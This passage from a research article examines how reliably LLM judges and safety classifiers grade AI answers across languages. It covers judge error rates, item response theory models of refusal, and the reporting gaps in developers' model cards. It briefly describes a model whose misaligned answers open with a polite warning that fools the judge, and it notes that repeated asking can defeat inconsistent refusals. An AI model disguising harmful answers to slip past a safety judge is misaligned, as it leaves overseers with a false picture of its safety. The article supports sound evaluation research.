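If researchers know how accurate the judge is, they can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

For the other language, this gives (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 10%, which is the correct rate. If they assume the judge is as accurate as it is in English, they get only 6.2%.

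A correction can also change how many bad answers the judge catches. Suppose a corrected model gives as many misaligned answers in the other language as before but now starts them with a polite warning, and the judge catches only 30% of them. The reported rate falls from 7.8% to 4.8%, although the model is no safer.

In the joint exercise, human reviewers disagreed with the judge most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

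Reviewers disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Swahili and Malay, they disagreed on at most 5%. So the judge doesn't simply make more errors in languages with fewer resources. Some of the variation comes from the prompts. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every language where they were tested, and the Cantonese test had none.

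A judge can agree with human reviewers on most answers and still miss many of the misaligned ones. In the invented example, the misaligned answers that the judge misses make up 4% of all answers in the other language, and the answers it wrongly flags make up another 1.8%. It would agree with a perfect human reviewer 94% of the time while missing two in every five misaligned answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, 0.73 in both Chinese and Bengali, and 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. The perfect scores are limited evidence of the judge's accuracy because there were only 30 answers per language, probably including just a few unsafe ones, and the evaluators read the Arabic, Korean and Swahili answers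 through Google Translate. In a larger comparison without humans, three LLM judges disagreed on 16.0% of answers in Javanese, 9.5% in English and 7.3% in Italian.

Specialised safety classifiers can do much worse. Mustafa and Wu cite tests from Singapore in which the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 79% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. A developer who used either classifier to check a correction in its weaker language would learn almost nothing about whether the correction had worked.

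Researchers often don't check how far safety tests can be trusted outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. It found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource work. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, and only four graded safety or toxicity.

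### Separating the model from the language

Even with perfect grading, a model might show a higher rate of harmful answers in Swahili because it is less safe in that language, or largely because of one badly translated prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together.

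They ran the MultiJail requests in ten languages on 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A configuration is one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for about 1.9 million answers in total. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ is how much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English. The second bracket describes the difficulty of the test, where β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The multiplier α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models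 from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose that α is 1, a model has a θ of 2.5 and a prompt has a β of 0.5. The difference between θ and β is 2, so the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. In Swahili it does so only 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1. This drop from 2 to 1 could come from γ, δ or τ. If the other models also do worse on most Swahili prompts, the drop comes mainly from γ. If only this model does worse, it comes from δ. If most models do worse on this prompt alone, it comes from τ.

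The researchers chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all the languages and held their τ close to zero to keep the scale comparable. This helps separate τ from γ, but γ and δ are harder to tell apart. If γ and every model's δ for Swahili rise by the same amount, all the predictions stay the same, so the data alone cannot show whether Swahili is a "difficult" language or all the models are less safe in it. How the effect is divided between γ and δ depends on statistical assumptions, but the risk to a Swahili speaker is the same either way.

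### Models that fail most often in English

The language in which a model is least safe varies between models. Models are usually said to be less safe in languages with less text, and Deng and colleagues found that they gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But in Zhang and colleagues' results, 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. On average, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models fit the usual claim better, and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

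The 22 configurations come from only six of the 16 underlying models, and four of those six are versions of Grok, so the reversal is less widespread than it looks. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages are small in absolute terms.

The researchers repeated the test with another collection, XSafety, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations left this group and eight more OpenAI configurations joined it, so which models look weakest in English depends partly on the prompts. The reversal may occur because requests written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the pattern also appears in XSafety, but XSafety's prompts are translations too. Requests written by native speakers might give a different result.

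The reversal doesn't mean low-resource languages are safe. About 44% of the prompts tested were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. A single test run can miss this inconsistency. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer.

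The researchers also hid all the results for one language at a time and tried to predict them. The AUC was 0.875, where 0.5 is chance. With no data from the hidden language, these predictions presumably depend mainly on each model's general safety and each prompt's difficulty in other languages. If so, the model and the content of the request may matter more than the language for this kind of refusal test, though this may not be true of a misaligned persona.

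### What developers and governments report

In the joint exercise, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over languages. Results outside English were usually slightly worse, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

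Developers' reports can be much less detailed. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists multilingual safety as one automated score across several languages, given only as a change from Gemini 3.0 Pro. A single score can hide a serious problem in one language. If it averaged 20 languages equally, a 10-point fall in Swahili and a 0.6-point rise in each of the others would still appear as a slight improvement.

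A multilingual test can also measure something other than safety. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that classifies content under a safety policy, but its multilingual test is a general knowledge exam translated into 14 languages. A model that answers exam questions well in those languages could still fail to recognise a threat or a scam.

A different language is a different setting, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

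### Refusal or character

Most of this testing concerns whether a model helps with a harmful request. The joint exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, but had no category for deception, sycophancy or harmful character. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that toxicity was the most common topic in the studies they reviewed. Zhang and colleagues report that models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse others. However, all their prompts came from collections of safety requests, so the result may not extend to how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful.

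A few tests come closer to measuring a model's character. Anthropic has tested for factual hallucinations in several languages and treats the results as part of honesty, although a model can state something false without intending to deceive. Lemofouet and colleagues mention Uhura, a benchmark that includes truthfulness in African languages. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the institutes' third joint exercise, which tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information and how they handle fraud and cybersecurity threats. These situations are more realistic than single questions, but an agent can leak information through carelessness alone.

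Tests of broad misalignment in several languages, such as the Tiny Aya experiment, still seem to come mainly from small research projects. They are also harder to grade than refusal tests, because a dishonest answer about money or family may contain no obviously dangerous instructions, and a judge has to understand what the answer implies. The institutes noticed that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where their reviewers said bluntness would seem impolite. A judge that expects English directness could mistake this indirectness for evasiveness, or miss real evasiveness because it sounds polite.

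Before using a judge for such a test, researchers could ask native speakers to write misaligned and ordinary answers in each language and see how many of each the judge flags. If it flags about 60% of the misaligned answers, they would need roughly 92 misaligned answers to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. If 10% of a model's own answers were misaligned, researchers would have to read about 920 to find that many. They should still collect some real failures after each correction, because the corrected model may fail in ways that the native speakers did not think of and that the judge flags less often.
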